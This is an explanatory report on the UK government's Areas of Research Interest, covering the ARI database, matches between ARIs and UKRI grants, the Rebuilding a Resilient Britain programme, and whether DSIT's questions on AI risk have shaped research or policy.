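A published question can affect policy only if a researcher who can answer it finds it and an official who can use the answer receives it. Until 2023 the questions were hard to find, because each department published its ARIs as a separate web page or PDF. Oliver and Boaz found these documents almost impossible to search or analyse. They commissioned a public database, which launched on 11 September 2023.

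### What the ARI database holds

Overton, a company that runs a large searchable collection of policy documents, built the ARI database with GO-Science, the Economic and Social Research Council and Transforming Evidence, a research group that Oliver co-directs. According to Overton's *Find out how our new platform will improve research-policy collaboration*, staff extracted each question from the departments' documents and gave it its own page.

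Overton counted 1,863 records three days after the launch. By January 2026 public bodies had published more than 2,500 ARIs, according to the revised paper by Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato. The database leaves out lists from parliaments and English local authorities, but Smithson and colleagues want it to cover every tier of government.

The table lists the main fields of a record, using DSIT's question about whether companies have enough incentive to manage the risks of AI as an example. The entries in the last column are illustrative, not copied from the real record.

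| Field | What it holds | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The department's own wording | Do companies have enough incentive to invest in managing AI risk? (shortened) |
| Department and question group | Who is asking, and under which heading | DSIT; assessing and preparing for risks |
| Background | A paragraph or two, often shared by the whole group | Blank, since DSIT planned to load its questions as single lines |
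| Dates | Publication and, if the department sets one, expiry | 26 February 2024; no expiry date |
| Contact details | Whom to approach with evidence | DSIT's online survey |
| Topics | General subject labels | Business; technology |
| Fields of research | Academic subjects suited to the question | Economics; law |
| Tags | Extra keywords for searching | AI safety; liability |
| Related questions | Similar questions from other departments | A question on regulatory problems for employers that use AI |
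| Related UKRI projects | Funded research on a similar subject, or led by someone with relevant expertise | A project on how insurance affects companies' spending on safety |

Software assigned the topics and the fields of research. The topics come from a classification that newspapers and magazines use, which covers many subjects but none in depth. The fields come from an academic classification, and a field counts as relevant if someone with that background would be well placed to answer the question. Around the time of the launch, Overton was still checking the software's choices with departments one question at a time. If the software had mistakenly labelled the question about incentives only as computer science, economists and lawyers browsing by field would not find it.

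Each record also has a marker showing whether the question is archived, meaning that a newer question has replaced it and the department no longer wants responses. If a department sets an expiry date, the software archives the question on that date. Neither feature deals with a department that has closed. Unless somebody intervenes, DSIT's questions could stay live in the database with contact details that no longer lead to the right official.

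Overton found related projects by using a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to compare the questions with UKRI's public register of grants. A project qualifies if its description is close in meaning to the question or suggests that the project's leader has relevant expertise. The database includes an explanation of why the work might be useful. Overton warns that the matched projects "don't necessarily answer the question" and offers them as a quick way to find people and institutions worth contacting.

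### How much relevant research already exists

Oliver, Shamash and colleagues took the comparison with UKRI grants further in a 2024 paper, *Assessing the overlap between UK government knowledge priorities and funder portfolios*. The Institute for Government reports their main result, that 81% of ARIs correlated with at least one existing grant. The Institute does not explain how they defined a correlation, and it gives no separate figure for AI.

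The method may resemble the one behind the database, because three of the paper's seven authors also work on Overton's matching tools. The three co-wrote *Overton Engage* (Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer database that matches academics to opportunities to advise policymakers.

When a question matches a grant, UKRI has funded work on a similar topic, but that work may not answer the question. Suppose UKRI had funded a project on how company boards oversee AI. Its description would be close to DSIT's question about incentives, and its leader might be worth contacting. But the project might cover only banks, still be running, or never measure what companies spend on safety. DSIT asked whether the incentives are sufficient, so an answer would have to compare that spending with the losses other people bear when a system fails. Officials would also need to know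 about the project to use its findings.

Before the 2024 paper, Oliver (2023) made a stronger claim in *Unlocking the value of universities for the nation*, writing that a significant body of evidence was already available for over 80% of ARIs, but did not set out the calculation. The figure may come from the same comparison with grants, since it is so close to 81% and Smithson and colleagues list Oliver's article under the title of the later paper. If so, the article describes "at least one grant" as "a significant body of evidence", which implies much more.

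Oliver used the figure to argue that universities should reward staff for evidence synthesis, which means combining existing studies to answer a policy question. A programme in which people, not software, looked for the evidence supports that argument better.

### Rebuilding a Resilient Britain

GO-Science launched Rebuilding a Resilient Britain in July 2020 to find research that could help the country recover from Covid-19 in the medium to long term. According to the Government Office for Science, the organisers went through about 1,500 ARI questions and grouped the relevant ones into nine themes. The chief scientific advisers and the Council for Science and Technology agreed the themes, and each had a working group. Member universities of the UPEN network nominated over 900 academics, and the organisers chose from them by expertise, also considering location, ethnicity, gender and career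 stage.

The groups separated gaps that needed new research from subjects with plenty of evidence that had not reached decision-makers. They also identified subjects with little evidence but strong demand from several departments. Oliver and Boaz, who ran the exercise, report that relevant evidence was available in over 89% of cases. This finding is more convincing than a software match because specialists had considered the questions, though here too, relevant evidence may not settle a question.

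GO-Science published the results in February 2021, seven months after the launch. Bea and Buckley (2023), in *Areas of Research Interest Summary Paper*, write that the programme influenced departments' spending review bids and later funding calls by UKRI and others. Smithson and colleagues add that it shaped a British Academy report on the long-term effects of Covid-19 and helped two research observatories choose their topics. One of the programme's papers made recommendations on the ethical use of AI and other emerging technologies.

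The programme has affected research and requests for funding, but none of these accounts traces a particular policy decision to it. They also show that turning a list of questions into usable evidence takes a lot of work. A similar group on DSIT's question about incentives would need economists, insurers, lawyers and people who have worked on safety inside AI companies, as well as officials with time to bring them together. Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato concluded from their years at GO-Science that publishing ARIs is not enough without skilled staff to do this work.

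### The usual routes from question to evidence

Without a programme on that scale, a researcher usually starts by emailing a department's shared inbox. For *Behind the scenes of the government's areas for research interest*, Waddington used freedom of information requests to ask the main departments what responses they had received from 2022 to 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office had left its ARI inbox unchecked for several months. Drawing on Waddington's article, Smithson and colleagues estimate that a few hundred researchers, out of more than 50,000, have engaged with UK-level ARIs. Most responses came from research-intensive universities, which can afford staff to follow the lists and organise replies.

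Other public bodies have attracted new contributors. The Welsh Senedd's pilot brought in nearly 90 submissions from 27 universities, mostly from people who had never dealt with the Senedd before, and Sport England received almost 200 responses to its 20 ARIs. It is harder to find out what happens to these responses. Smithson and colleagues found no public evidence that any UK policy institution systematically tracks how it uses the material researchers send in. GO-Science advises departments to tell contributors what was helpful and what was used, but researchers often hear nothing.

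Workshops let researchers and officials talk before anyone writes a proposal. DWP ran half-day "ARI roadshows" at universities including Bristol, Cambridge, Sheffield, Manchester, Newcastle and Durham, and moved them online during the pandemic. Academics presented relevant work, and officials discussed future projects the department could contribute to. GO-Science reports that the roadshows widened DWP's network and led researchers to submit grant applications on its questions. The Institute for Government heard that DWP's workshops had also led to a collaborative PhD on algorithmic bias (systematic unfairness in a computer system's results). This is the clearest example of an ARI activity leading to research on an AI risk. The Institute does not say what the PhD found or whether DWP changed anything because of it.

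Fellowships and secondments place researchers in departments for months, but most have no formal connection to ARIs. UKRI matches its policy fellows to departments by expertise and by the needs departments describe. An economist could therefore spend a year in government working on AI without hearing about DSIT's question about incentives.

Departments also commission work themselves. Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato surveyed the officials most involved with ARIs about their departments' three main ways of engaging with academics. Officials mentioned research projects 11 times and advisory groups eight times, but evidence synthesis only three times and fellowships twice. Departments had no clear process for choosing between these methods, even though the researchers found that much of the relevant evidence often existed already. In 2020 the former business department was spending over £15 million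 a year on external research, and its list that year separated projects it was about to put out to contract from longer-term questions. DSIT made no such distinction among its AI questions.

Researchers can cite an ARI in a grant application to show that government wants the work. GO-Science says that the research councils look at ARIs when they allocate funds. Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato are more doubtful, because funders did not appear able to track which proposals used ARIs, and it was unclear how the lists affected later investments. According to the National Audit Office's *Well managed risk taking key to boosting pioneering research and innovation*, UKRI assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants in 2023–24. With so many applications, people outside the assessment will not notice a citation unless someone records it in a searchable form.

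The link to funding is stronger in a few departments. The health department's ARIs inform the work of the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which invests over £1 billion a year. The Ministry of Justice has used its ARIs to obtain more than £3.5 million for its evidence needs. For AI risk, the nearest equivalent is AISI. Its Alignment Project had grown to as much as £27 million by March 2026 (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), but AISI awards that money under its own research agenda, not DSIT's list.

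### Criticisms of ARIs, and how far they apply to AI risk

No one has systematically evaluated whether ARIs achieve what their publishers want. Much of the detailed evidence comes from people who helped run the system. Boaz and Oliver (2023), in *How well do the UK government's areas of research interest work*, interviewed 25 researchers, civil servants, intermediaries and funders. They treated ARIs as "boundary objects", which different groups can share but use for different purposes. With Cuccato, they reported that ARIs had connected academics with officials and helped broaden a research programme on land use from biodiversity to social and urban questions.

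Researchers at UPEN and its member universities also have a stake in the system, but they are critical of it. Smithson and colleagues cite a 2024 UPEN report by Heckels to argue that ARIs can help researchers who have no contacts in government, but that writing the lists can be neglected where departments lack dedicated staff. The Institute for Government, which does not run any part of the system, calls the story "broadly positive" but heard four complaints relevant to AI.

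Some policy officials did not know what ARIs were for, and found them abstract compared with the issues taking up their time. Academics often asked when they should get in touch and whether departments wanted existing research. Supporters reply that an ARI can be broad because it is only meant to start a conversation. This is a fair defence if an official is available to talk. Otherwise the department has to be clearer in writing, and the Institute recommends that it specify what evidence it wants and in what format. For example, the wording of DSIT's question about incentives leaves open whether officials wanted an estimate of spending on safety, a comparison of liability laws or a set of policy options.

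Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato found that departments use ARIs internally to negotiate budgets and priorities with policy colleagues. But support from policy teams is uneven, particularly where the CSA leads the drafting and has little influence over those teams. This should have been less of a problem at DSIT, where the policy teams drafted their own questions, but the government has now divided those teams between departments, and their new colleagues had no part in writing the list.

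The complaint about slow timescales is stronger for AI, because AI systems can change substantially within months, while a research project may take years from application to publication. ARIs are meant for medium- and long-term needs, and Smithson and colleagues accept that departments will keep using consultants when they need advice quickly. DSIT's request for risk scenarios one year ahead is therefore poorly suited to an ARI. Its question about incentives will stay relevant for longer, because liability law and insurance change more slowly than AI models. A department could keep questions like that in a three-year list and put urgent ones to a standing group of experts.

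Secrecy is the hardest problem. Some departments keep sensitive topics off their lists, and the Institute points out that even a conversation starter on security can require a lot of internal consultation. GO-Science still encourages departments to consider including research topics from the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal assessment of major threats. Departments can phrase some of these topics as general questions. For example, officials can ask which institutions would cope badly if AI systems failed, without revealing which weaknesses they have already found.

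That approach fails when the answer depends on the sensitive details, as with the crisis plans that DSIT wanted tested. Publishing a precise question about how a model could help an attacker might itself help attackers. Such work has to go to people with security clearance, so a public list will always give an incomplete picture of the AI risks that worry officials most. The question about incentives has a different obstacle, since the companies may not want to share their spending figures.

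### Has anyone used DSIT's AI questions?

There appears to be no documented case of a DSIT AI question leading to a grant, a fellowship, a commissioned study or a policy decision. AISI's grants for research on how institutions withstand AI and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's work on liability cover some of the same topics, but neither appears to have started from the list. As in the comparison with UKRI grants, a shared topic does not show that the questions had any influence.

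Someone may still have used the questions. A researcher may have cited one in an application that UKRI has no easy way to find, or an official may have read a study received through DSIT's survey. Research can also change how officials think about a problem without leading to a decision that can be traced to it. GO-Science recommends that departments periodically check whether grant applications, funding tenders and academic publications cite their ARIs. DSIT does not seem to have published the results of any such check for its AI questions.
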